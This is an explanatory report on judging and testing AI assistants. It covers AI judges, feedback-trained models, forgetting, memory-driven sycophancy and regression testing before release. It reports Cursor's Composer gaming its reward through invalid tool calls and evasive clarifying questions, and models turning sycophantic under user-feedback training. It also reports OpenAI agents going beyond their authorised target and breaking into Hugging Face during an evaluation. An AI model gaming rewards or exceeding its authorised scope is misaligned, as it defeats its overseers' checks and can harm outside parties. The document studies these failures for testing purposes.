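| Shares the assistant's beliefs | 95% | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Disagrees at random | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Recognises half of the mistakes | 95% | 50% | 86% | 88% |

Only the last reviewer improves accuracy, and the shop can't identify it from the overall agreement rate. The shop needs to know how often the reviewer approves wrong decisions.

Mancoridis and Hitzig's evidence for a link between self-agreement and mistakes is limited. The link appeared across only ten models, and within a single model, greater agreement on a concept didn't predict more mistakes on that concept. The link also weakened substantially when they left out the test with incomplete explanations. In many of the tests, "yes" counts as agreement, so a model that approves almost anything looks consistent. They acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistent use of a concept,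 and that their data can't show that self-agreement causes mistakes. Still, they recommend using low-cost agreement tests to identify models that may need an outside reviewer.

### What a panel is worth

Using several judges is an obvious way to reduce errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

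If the judges always make the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, just like each judge alone. Real panels fall between this case and full independence. If all three judges share a single verdict in 40% of cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is right about 86% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap in a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is

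k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With φ = 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine AI judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the panel would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

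But the shop can't pick the best judge without some correct labels. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first dataset, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge chosen at random. A panel therefore offers some protection against choosing a bad judge, but its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because even when all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were right only 91% of the time.

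Repeated votes from one AI judge add little evidence, less than votes from different models. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated votes from the same model. At a correlation of 0.7, five votes provide as much evidence as 1.3 independent votes. Different models can still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, the instructions or the training seed didn't eliminate shared errors, and that its ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes.

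### Are people better judges?

Human raters also disagree and make careless mistakes, so an AI judge's agreement with them should be measured against how well people agree with one another on the same items, not against perfect agreement. When Yang and colleagues made this comparison on 200 answers to technical questions, the best judge's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.62, compared with 0.56 for people. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the best judge reached 0.75 and people reached 0.92. Judges can do as well as people on some tasks and clearly worse on others.

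Norman and colleagues report that the best judges agreed with people on about 85% of MT-Bench pairs but had a kappa of only around 0.5. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but correcting 85% for chance gives a kappa of 0.78 if the three labels (first answer, second answer or tie) are equally common. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the 85% excludes pairs that people called ties. If so, the judges chose winners fairly well but were poor at recognising ties.

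A judge's performance also varies between tasks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right. Claude Opus 4.6 scored a kappa of 0.88 on JudgeBench, so the strongest judges can be very good at this kind of task.

People's errors also overlap less. Kohli's corresponding figures for human annotators are 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human majority defined the right answers, so a misconception that most people shared wouldn't count as an error. But using one judge for every label repeats its errors throughout the training data, while many of the mistakes that different raters make cancel out.

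### Remedies

#### Asking in both orders

The simplest remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare the two answers in both orders and accept a verdict only if the results agree. This doubles the number of judgments and can discard correct verdicts. In *Judging the Judges*, it lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 points on LLMBar, a test in which one answer is clearly better. A developer who only needs training labels can drop the pairs with contradictory verdicts or send them to people.

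#### Writing a rubric

A rubric replaces a general question about quality with narrower ones, which makes it easier to see why a reply scored badly. But the judge still has to apply it correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained against weak judges earned steadily higher rewards while their scores from a separate reference panel levelled off. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to errors in the reward. Both could be right if the errors were mostly consistent in the first paper and mostly random in the second.

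Examples in the judge's instructions can also bias it. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that a judge accepted about 82% of answers when most of the examples had the verdict "yes", which was 27 points more than with balanced examples on one dataset and 16 points more on another. Examples that leaned equally far towards "no" didn't make the judge stricter by as much.

#### Checking facts with a program

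If part of an answer has a checkable result, the developer can have a program score that part instead of the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a rubric that separates checkable criteria from fuzzy ones. The researchers trained their judge on the median scores of several stronger models, and for checkable criteria they also trained it to extract the relevant value. A shop, for example, can check the deadline in an answer against its database and ask the judge only about the tone and the explanation. This doesn't work for whole tasks such as creative writing, where no program can establish quality.

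#### Calibrating against human labels

The shop can calibrate a judge by measuring its errors on a sample of replies that people have labelled. If the judge approves 90% of good replies and 30% of bad ones, and approves 78% of all the assistant's replies, the true share of good replies is

(0.78 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 80%

This corrects the average but doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. It also requires a fair number of human labels. Kohli cites a proof that, when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

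Training can make the correction out of date. If the judge later approves 84% of replies, the same calculation puts the share of good replies at 90%. But the assistant may have learned to write bad replies that the judge approves. If the judge now approves 60% of bad replies, the true share is still 80%, and training has raised the score without improving that share. The shop therefore needs people to keep labeling new replies during training.

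Changing the judge also requires a new sample. Yang and colleagues found no reliable improvement between successive MiniMax models, from M2 to M2.7, on any of their datasets. But a newer judge that is no more accurate overall can still make different errors, so its scores may change when the replies haven't.

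## What changes when a system goes on learning in use?

After release, an AI assistant that handles refunds can change with experience in three ways. Its developer can use customers' reactions to update its parameters (weights), which changes its answers to everyone. The software around the model can save notes about a customer and add them to that customer's later prompts, which changes the assistant's answers to that customer until someone deletes the notes. If the assistant consults other agents about a request, their messages become part of its input and can change its decision on that request.

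The shop can narrow down why an answer changed by repeating the question from a new account with the other agents disconnected. If the answer still differs from last month's, the weights or the standing instructions have probably changed.

### Training on users' reactions

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its replies to specific people. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, within hours Tay was repeating users' racially and politically charged messages, and eventually produced its own. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users, apologised and took Tay offline. A chatbot can repeat someone's words without any change to its weights, so it's unclear how much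 of this behaviour Tay had learned.

Learning in use can also go wrong without hostile users, because a deployed system affects the data it learns from. Sculley and colleagues at Google described these feedback loops in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). In a direct loop, a model influences which data it is later trained on. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through their effects on the world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. Changing the first alters what people click, and the second learns from those clicks. Sculley and colleagues suggested making some choices at random or keeping some data out of the model's influence.

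#### Cursor's code suggestions

Cursor, a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains the model on these choices. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

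0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The same principle applies when a benchmark penalises wrong answers to discourage guessing.

The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The model handled over 400 million requests a day.

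The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected fewer. That would be an improvement for programmers, although accepted code can still be wrong.

The reward also creates a direct feedback loop. When the model shows nothing, Cursor doesn't find out whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion. If the model wrongly learns to show suggestions only 1% of the time in some situation, 1,000 occurrences of that situation will produce only about ten reactions that could correct it.

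Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version every five hours if it passes tests for significant regressions. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

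Composer also learned to exploit two flaws in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, a real attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, while an invalid request scores 0. This continued until Cursor counted invalid requests as failures. Composer also began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

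Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of exploitation is harder to get away with when the users are real than in simulated tasks. That is plausible for code, because programmers can run it, but a customer who gets a refund she isn't owed has no reason to complain.

#### Hearts at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's assistant on heart reactions, which users add to about 0.1% of its messages. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, a weight of 0.1 on hearts increased heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the larger increase is about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

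Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. With too much optimisation, the model began ending conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also penalised some appropriate refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Before this training, the reward model's scores had predicted the heart rates of ten model versions with a correlation of 0.95, but nobody had trained those versions to earn hearts. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings.

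### What happens over weeks of updates

Small errors in judging users' reactions can build up when a model learns every day. Kongsilp (2026) tested this in *Learning through Discernment* with small Qwen models that attempted 30 tasks a day, mostly in a simulated online shop. Each night, Kongsilp trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. The models were scored out of 100 on tasks they had never trained on.

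When the model learned from true outcomes, its average score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When it learned from its own judgments of its attempts, the score reached 55 by day 7 and fell to 27 by day 14. Letting it see the user's reaction as well didn't prevent the decline. In a year-long run of that version, the score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, while a model that learned from true outcomes ended at 61.

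Kongsilp then used a separate, frozen model to judge users' reactions, so that training couldn't alter the judge. The judge still made mistakes. Simulated users sometimes thanked the assistant for trying and left without buying anything, and one version of the judge counted some of these reactions as successes. Three of the five runs using that version collapsed after the first night, when they had learned from one to three such failures.

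An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and departures as success, down from 15.8%. With this judge, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though nearly all their lessons were correct. Kongsilp attributes the decline to too few lessons.

Even a system that reads users' reactions perfectly can't learn from them what the users don't know. In a customer-service test where customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed their request, 80% of the accepted lessons came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. A shop that trains its refund assistant on customers' thanks would have the same problem, and should check the assistant's decisions against its order records instead.

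Across 97 runs of 14 days, those with more failures among their lessons tended to end with much lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). Causation may run both ways, because a model that has collapsed also produces more failures for the judge to misread. The experiment is also narrower than the scores suggest. Most of the improvement in the online shop came from learning to complete a purchase. The models bought something in 19% of test tasks at first and in 99% after training on true outcomes, but the purchases were no better. The models were very small, and Kongsilp designed the shop's simulated users.

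### Catastrophic forgetting

Learning a new task may also overwrite an old skill, even when the new lessons are correct. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a model uses the same weights for many tasks.

Training a model to get a new example right can make it get an old one wrong. Suppose a model predicts w₁a + w₂b from two inputs, a and b. Both weights are 1, so it correctly predicts 2 for the old example (1, 1). The developer now trains it to predict 3 for (1, 0). Only w₁ affects this prediction, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The model now predicts 4 instead of 2 for the old example. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples, but training on the new example alone doesn't lower w₂.

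Forgetting can be severe in language models. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on other general-knowledge questions fell by 89% when they trained all its weights, and by 71% when they trained an adapter. Adapters therefore protect poorly against forgetting, although developers often expect them to reduce it.

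#### Replaying old data

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the two-weight model, training that included the old example would find the weights that fit both. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained a model on six tasks in sequence. After five further updates, the model kept 19.3% of its recall of the first task without replay and 84.8% when half of each task's training material came from earlier tasks. Replay raised average recall over the whole sequence from 12.6% to 31.0%, but that was only about half of what training on everything together achieved.

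Developers also use replay on full-size models. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, on a mixture that includes some of its original training data and new answers generated by the unmodified model.

A developer who doesn't have the original data can generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had models write text without a prompt and used it for replay. They minimised

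L = L_new + λ · L_replay

where L_new is the loss on the new task, and L_replay can be the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions on the replayed text. A larger λ holds the old predictions in place more firmly. When they taught a small Llama model to write code for designing computer chips, this almost eliminated forgetting on science and general-knowledge tests.

This works only if the model has spare capacity. If the example model had only one weight, no value of that weight could give 2 for the old example and 3 for the new one. Marek and colleagues found the same trade-off in very small language models that had trained so long that they had little room left for new information.

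Self-generated replay might also lose rare skills over many updates, as happens in model collapse. Marek and colleagues prevented all forgetting in a sequence of four simple tasks, but Cursor makes far more updates than that in a week. A shop could reduce this risk by keeping a permanent set of real gift requests and replaying them at every update.

#### Limiting how far the model moves

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. Losses are averages over other tasks, and a negative loss is a slight improvement.

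| New task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it has just written, while the fine-tuning here used a larger model's answers. Suppose an assistant correctly refuses a request with one wording in 80% of replies and another wording in 5%, and makes the wrong decision in the other 15%. Reinforcement learning can remove the errors and keep the two wordings in the same proportion, which gives a KL divergence of 0.16 from the original model. Fine-tuning on examples that all use the rarer wording also removes the errors, but the divergence is 3.0.

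*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that this distance, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting whatever the training method. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. Fine-tuning on labels chosen to keep the distance as small as possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues agree that training on the model's own answers is what reduces forgetting, but in their experiments the distance didn't always predict it. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning also made little difference in most of their tests.

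Fine-tuning can get most of the same benefit if the model writes new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. This protects old skills but doesn't ensure that what the model newly learns is correct. Kongsilp's models also trained on their own attempts, and they got worse because the judge accepted bad ones.

Lin and colleagues limited the update in another way. Their model had a million memory slots, and each word activated only a few of them. They changed only the slots that the new fact activated much more than ordinary text did. The general-knowledge score fell by 11% instead of 89%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. The method requires a model with this kind of memory built in.

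#### A fixed reference

A KL penalty needs a frozen copy of the model as a reference, and the developer has to decide how often to replace it. Keeping the same reference limits the total change, because repeating ideal training with the same reward and reference gives the same result. If each update uses the previous version as its reference, the penalty limits only the change in each step, and the effect of a small reward bonus compounds, as it can when each new model learns from the last one's outputs. But a fixed reference also resists changes the shop wants, such as a new refund deadline, so the shop should replace it after checking that a new version is good.

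### What the system remembers about a user

Stored memories can change an assistant's answers without any training. Remembering that a customer prefers short replies is useful, but her beliefs about the refund deadline shouldn't affect whether she gets a refund. *PersistBench* (2026) calls it memory-induced sycophancy when a question has a neutral, factual answer and the assistant's reply inappropriately defers to a belief or trait stored in its memory.

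*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three memory systems with five families of models. Simulated users expressed plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and moral questions over several messages. Memory increased sycophancy in every condition, with rates up to 40% higher than when the model had the earlier conversation itself in its input.

When an assistant repeats a customer's earlier mistake, the main cause seems to be what its memory software saves. Suppose a customer writes that she has 60 days to return an order, and the assistant corrects her. Software that extracts short notes from the customer's messages may save "return window: 60 days" and omit the correction. If she asks about another order a month later, the note can lead the assistant to repeat her mistake, while a new customer gets the right answer. The error lasts until someone changes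 or deletes the note.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used a memory that summarises the user's personality in up to 20 sentences, which leaves out even more of what the assistant said. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that more sophisticated memory systems tended to personalise answers more excessively, and that models with memory used more deferential and agreeable language. One of its prompts instructed the model to act as the user's friend and make replies personal and engaging, which may have encouraged this.

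Memories are easier to repair than weights because people can read and delete them. Bensal and colleagues tested three modest changes to a memory system, which substantially reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts. There is less evidence for relying on users to inspect the memories stored about them. A customer who believes the window is 60 days won't see anything wrong with the note. The shop could avoid the problem by making the refund decision in a separate request that contains only the order and the policy, then using the customer's memory to write the reply. It can check for remaining effects by running the same request with and without the stored notes.

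### When agents listen to each other

Groups of agents can lose the benefit of several opinions by sharing them too early. Suppose 15 agents each have a 70% chance of making the right refund decision, with independent errors. If they answer separately, the majority is right about 95% of the time. If they answer in turn, and each agent copies the leading answer once it is two votes ahead, the majority is right only 84% of the time. Two early mistakes can be enough to make every later agent copy the wrong decision, and the resulting near-unanimous vote looks like strong evidence.

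Language models conform in this way to some extent. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) tested models on reasoning problems alongside other agents that gave wrong answers. They examined how the majority's size and the interaction's length affected conformity, and tried to reduce it by giving models stronger personas and having them reflect on their answers.

Discussion improves accuracy only if it corrects more agents than it misleads. When 70% of the agents start with the right answer, those who are wrong must switch answers at more than 2.3 times the rate of those who are right. The small Qwen and Llama models gave up right answers much more readily than wrong ones when users objected. If they responded to other agents in the same way, they would fall far short of that ratio.

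Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Debate or Vote* that a simple majority vote accounted for most of the gains earlier researchers had attributed to debate between agents. In their mathematical model, debate alone doesn't change the expected share of correct answers.

The shop should therefore record each agent's first answer before showing that agent the others' answers. It can then see whether later agreement came from independent judgement or copying. If the shop allows discussion, it can require an agent to cite something checkable, such as the delivery date, before changing its answer. Independent answers don't help with mistakes that all the agents already share, as with panels of AI judges.

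An error that spreads during a discussion normally affects only that task. It lasts longer if the software saves the group's conclusion as a memory, or if the developer uses the transcript as training data.

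## How are updates tested before release?

Suppose the company that supplies the refund assistant's model releases a new version, and the shop has to decide whether to switch. The shop has to test whether each reply has the properties that matter. It can't just compare each reply with an expected one, as engineers do with ordinary software, because two correct replies to a customer can share hardly any words.

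### Three tests for the refund assistant

A program can check some of these properties, such as whether the assistant called the payment tool, gave the right delivery date, and recorded its decision in the format the accounting software needs. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes golden sets, in which experts pair typical questions with the facts a good answer must contain. Tone is harder to check. If the shop uses an AI judge for tone, the same judge should grade both versions, because different judges make different errors.

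In a metamorphic test, the tester changes the input in a way that should either keep the answer the same or change it in a known direction, then compares the new answer with the original. The table shows one property check and two metamorphic tests.

| Test | What the shop does | When the assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| Property check | Requests a refund for an order delivered 45 days ago | It pays nothing, gives the correct delivery date and the 30-day limit, and records a refusal in the right format |
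| Metamorphic: same answer | Repeats a request, adding that the customer is certain she qualifies | Its decision stays the same |
| Metamorphic: different answer | Moves the delivery date in the test database from 31 days ago to 30 and leaves the message alone | Its decision changes from refusal to approval |

An assistant that refuses everybody could pass the first two tests but would fail the third. One that has wrongly learned a 60-day window would pass only the second, because it would approve the request with and without the customer's claim.

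The second test needs no answer key, so the shop can run it on thousands of past requests without labelling them. Zhou recommends the same approach for finding bias, using pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail such as the person's age, gender or ethnicity. The shop should also repeat the unchanged request, as in tests for sycophancy, to see how much the answers vary by chance.

Experts can notice problems that no program checks for. For high-risk uses, Zhou suggests first running the system alongside the existing process and recording its outputs without acting on them. A limited release can follow, with rules set in advance for when to stop it.

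### Why the average can mislead

Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 test cases right, and the new one fixes 40 cases and breaks 30. Accuracy rises from 80% to 81%, but the 30 broken cases, called negative flips, make up 3% of the total. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the 800 cases the old version got right, which gives 3.75%. Published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

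Even the one-point rise may be luck. McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired results, ignores the 930 cases on which the two versions agree. If the update made no difference to overall accuracy, each of the other 70 cases would be equally likely to be a fix or a breakage. With b fixes and c breakages, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 30)² / 70 = 1.43

This gives a p-value of about 0.23, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time. An exact calculation, which is better for small counts, gives 0.28. Neither is strong evidence of an improvement.

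Pairing still makes the comparison more precise. If the shop had tested the two versions on separate sets of 1,000 cases, the same accuracies would have given a p-value of about 0.57, because one set might have been easier than the other.

McNemar's test only compares the number of fixes with the number of breakages. An update that fixed 300 cases and broke 300 would have a p-value of 1, although it changed the result for 600 cases. The test also gives every case the same weight. If the 30 broken cases were all gift requests, or all led to wrong payments, the shop might reject the update no matter how many other cases it fixed, so it also needs to read the broken cases.

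### Sample size and repeated runs

If fixes and breakages kept occurring at the same rates, the shop would need to test about 5,500 cases for an 80% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05. Detecting rare failures also takes large samples. If 300 cases in a row pass, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. With only 25 cases, a system with a 10% failure rate would still have a 7% chance of passing them all.

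Running each case only once also makes chance variation look like regressions. Suppose each version has a 50% chance of getting each of 120 of the 1,000 cases right. A single run of each version would produce about 30 fixes and 30 breakages among these cases alone. If the update also fixed ten other cases and broke none, the expected result would be 40 fixes and 30 breakages, as in the example. The shop can detect this variation by running the old version twice and counting how many cases change between right and wrong.

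It should then rerun the broken cases several times on both versions, because the old version's single success may have been luck. A drop from ten successes in ten runs to two is almost certainly a regression, while a drop from nine to eight is very weak evidence of one. Sheng and Lu cite a 2026 proposal by Cacioli that uses repeated sampling in this way to measure changes on individual cases.

With n cases and K runs of each version per case, the squared standard error of the change in accuracy is

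(V_case + V_run/K) / n

V_case is the variance of the true change from case to case, and V_run is the variance that chance adds when each version runs once. In the example they are about 0.01 and 0.06, so the standard error is 0.84 percentage points. Running each case ten times reduces it to 0.40 points. Testing 10,000 different cases once each takes the same number of runs and reduces it to 0.26 points. New cases therefore give a more precise estimate of the average, if the shop has the resources to label them, but repeated runs are better for finding out which requests broke.

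A small study of Anthropic's models shows why specific checks are useful and why a few runs are hard to interpret. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) wrote 25 prompts asking for login functions, data validation and structured output such as JSON, a strict format that other programs read. They ran each prompt by hand three to five times on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. The database and login functions stayed stable across models, but the JSON tasks varied more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt required Python, and some models added explanations when told to return only code. A person might not mind these differences, but they could break a program that expects a particular format.

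One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure without announcing it, but chance is at least as plausible an explanation. A model that writes a passing function 80% of the time has about a one in four chance of passing all three runs one day and failing at least one of three the next. Some of the comparisons were also between Anthropic's small and large models, which differ more than a model and its direct successor do.

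### Can anyone predict which cases will break?

Testing would take less work if testers knew which requests an update was likely to break. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in six updates to open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They focused on five, because the sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, was such a large improvement that the old model had few correct answers to lose. The five updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, but each also broke some answers that had been correct. On HumanEval, a programming test, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 problems, and each update failed 10 to 17 of those. In a trivia example, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, and its successor chose the howler monkey.

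The old version's uncertainty predicts which cases an update will break much better on some tests than on others. Sheng and Lu measured how often the old version had been less confident about a broken case than about an unbroken one (chance would give 0.5). The scores were 0.74 to 0.84 on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro but only 0.44 to 0.64 on the coding test HumanEval. Developers who test only the cases on which the old version was uncertain could therefore miss many regressions.

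The new version's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For code and harder mathematics, adding a measure of how differently the two versions rated the same answer often helped. One such measure is how much more probability the new version assigns to its answer than the old version does. Confidence works less well for code, perhaps because one faulty line can make a program wrong even when the model is confident about the whole. No measure was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat using the best one alone.

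These tests used only questions that the old version had answered correctly, and an operator usually doesn't know which those are. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the new version's confidence dropped from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63 on MMLU-Pro. Low confidence then no longer distinguishes regressions from questions that both versions get wrong.

The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This fixed some regressions but lost some of the new version's improvements. Of the three cases they highlight, only one produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or three of its 164 problems. They also chose the warning sign after seeing the results. All the models answered without an explicit reasoning phase, and most of the measures need access to a model's internal probabilities, which a customer of a commercial model may not have.

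### Training updates that break less

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues framed the problem as improving a model while keeping its negative flip rate at zero or below a set limit. They turned the limit into a distillation term in the training loss that penalises the new model for departing from the old model's predictions. Other researchers combine the predictions of several models, or keep the old model running and choose between its answer and the new model's for each request.

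Another method, weight interpolation, averages the parameters of the old and new models. *RAGFlip* (2026) credits Schumann and colleagues with using it in 2024 to reduce negative flips while keeping the update's gains. Suppose a model's score for each case is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the model is right when the score is positive. An update moves one case from −0.5 to +1 and another from +1 to −0.5. Averaging the old and new weights gives both cases a score of +0.25, so the averaged model gets both right. A case that moves from +0.5 to −1 would still break, because its averaged score is −0.25. A language model's output isn't a weighted sum of its inputs, so the effect of averaging may be less predictable.

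In 2024 Echterhoff and colleagues proposed MUSCLE, which trains an adapter to make a new language model more compatible with the old version. More recent papers address narrower problems. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) considers classifiers that gain new categories. If the shop adds "exchange" to "approve" and "refuse", the three categories must share the same space, and requests that were safely on one side of a boundary may end up on the other. The method tries to preserve the old distances between categories. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* teaches a model that can already answer questions about images to decline unanswerable ones. The model may replace its answer with a refusal but not with a different answer, and the researchers set the threshold for refusing by measuring how many correct answers it would lose on images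 they had held back.

Compatibility training also works against changes that the shop wants. If the shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14, approving a request on day 20 becomes wrong, so the shop has to remove such cases before training the new version to match the old one.

None of these methods helps when someone replaces a part of the system other than the model. *RAGFlip* studies updates to the search component that finds documents for a model, and treats the loss of results on individual queries as negative flips. If the refund assistant's search tool starts returning last year's policy page, the assistant can give wrong answers even though its model hasn't changed.

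### A frozen suite for regulated software

In healthcare or finance, a company may have to show an auditor how it checked each update. Zhou proposes a frozen regression suite, a compact set of test cases that stays the same across versions. The proposal draws on earlier research and on experience with an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software. A regression there might be the assistant giving the wrong range of dates for a patient's visit, or giving medical advice when it should only explain the software.

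The test suite covers the system's main uses and past failures. Some tests check factual accuracy, and others check whether the system still refuses requests outside its purpose. To test privacy, the company plants invented names and record numbers in the test data, then tries to get the system to reveal them. When testers find a new way to make the system break its rules, they add it to the suite permanently.

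The company runs the whole suite whenever it changes the model, the prompt templates or the way the system ranks documents, and after any major update to the documents. It looks for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of the planted data and larger differences between groups of users, but doesn't require the new version to produce the same text as the old one. It keeps the results as a record of why it accepted or rejected the update.

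Freezing the test suite makes versions comparable, but the cases gradually stop representing what users ask. The shop can keep the frozen cases and add a second set that it refreshes regularly. It should also run the old version on each new case. Otherwise, it can't tell a regression from an old weakness that nobody had tested.

### Deciding what blocks a release

A release gate is a rule that stops an update if it fails a particular test. Chishti and colleagues propose that the company using a model write a "production contract" with a threshold for each kind of risk. Their example is a coding assistant that must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, produce valid JSON every time and have no security violations. With separate thresholds, a gain in one area can't compensate for a failure in another. The researchers chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition. They leave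 open how to set thresholds and how many test runs the thresholds require.

Someone has to decide exactly what a written rule means before writing tests for it. For example, a shop's rule of "refunds within 30 days of delivery" doesn't specify which date counts when an order arrives in two parcels. Once the shop has decided, it can write test cases on both sides of the limit and cases in which two rules conflict, such as a late request for a faulty product. It also needs to decide how to respond to each kind of failure. A payment outside the policy might block the release, a rise in requests passed to staff might prompt a review, and longer explanations might only go into the release notes.

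Zhou recommends making these rules explicit and dividing the work between the developers, an independent testing group and experts in the field. The developers are the most likely to see a failed test as unfair. In the shop, the head of customer service could make the final decision on refund errors, and an engineer could make it on formats. Someone also needs the authority to block an update over a problem that no test covers. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, testers felt that something was off, but the formal results looked good.

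A developer can turn an incident into a release test, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. The test checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did so in none. OpenAI also tests new models with jailbreaks, which are prompts that earlier testers used to get past a model's safeguards.

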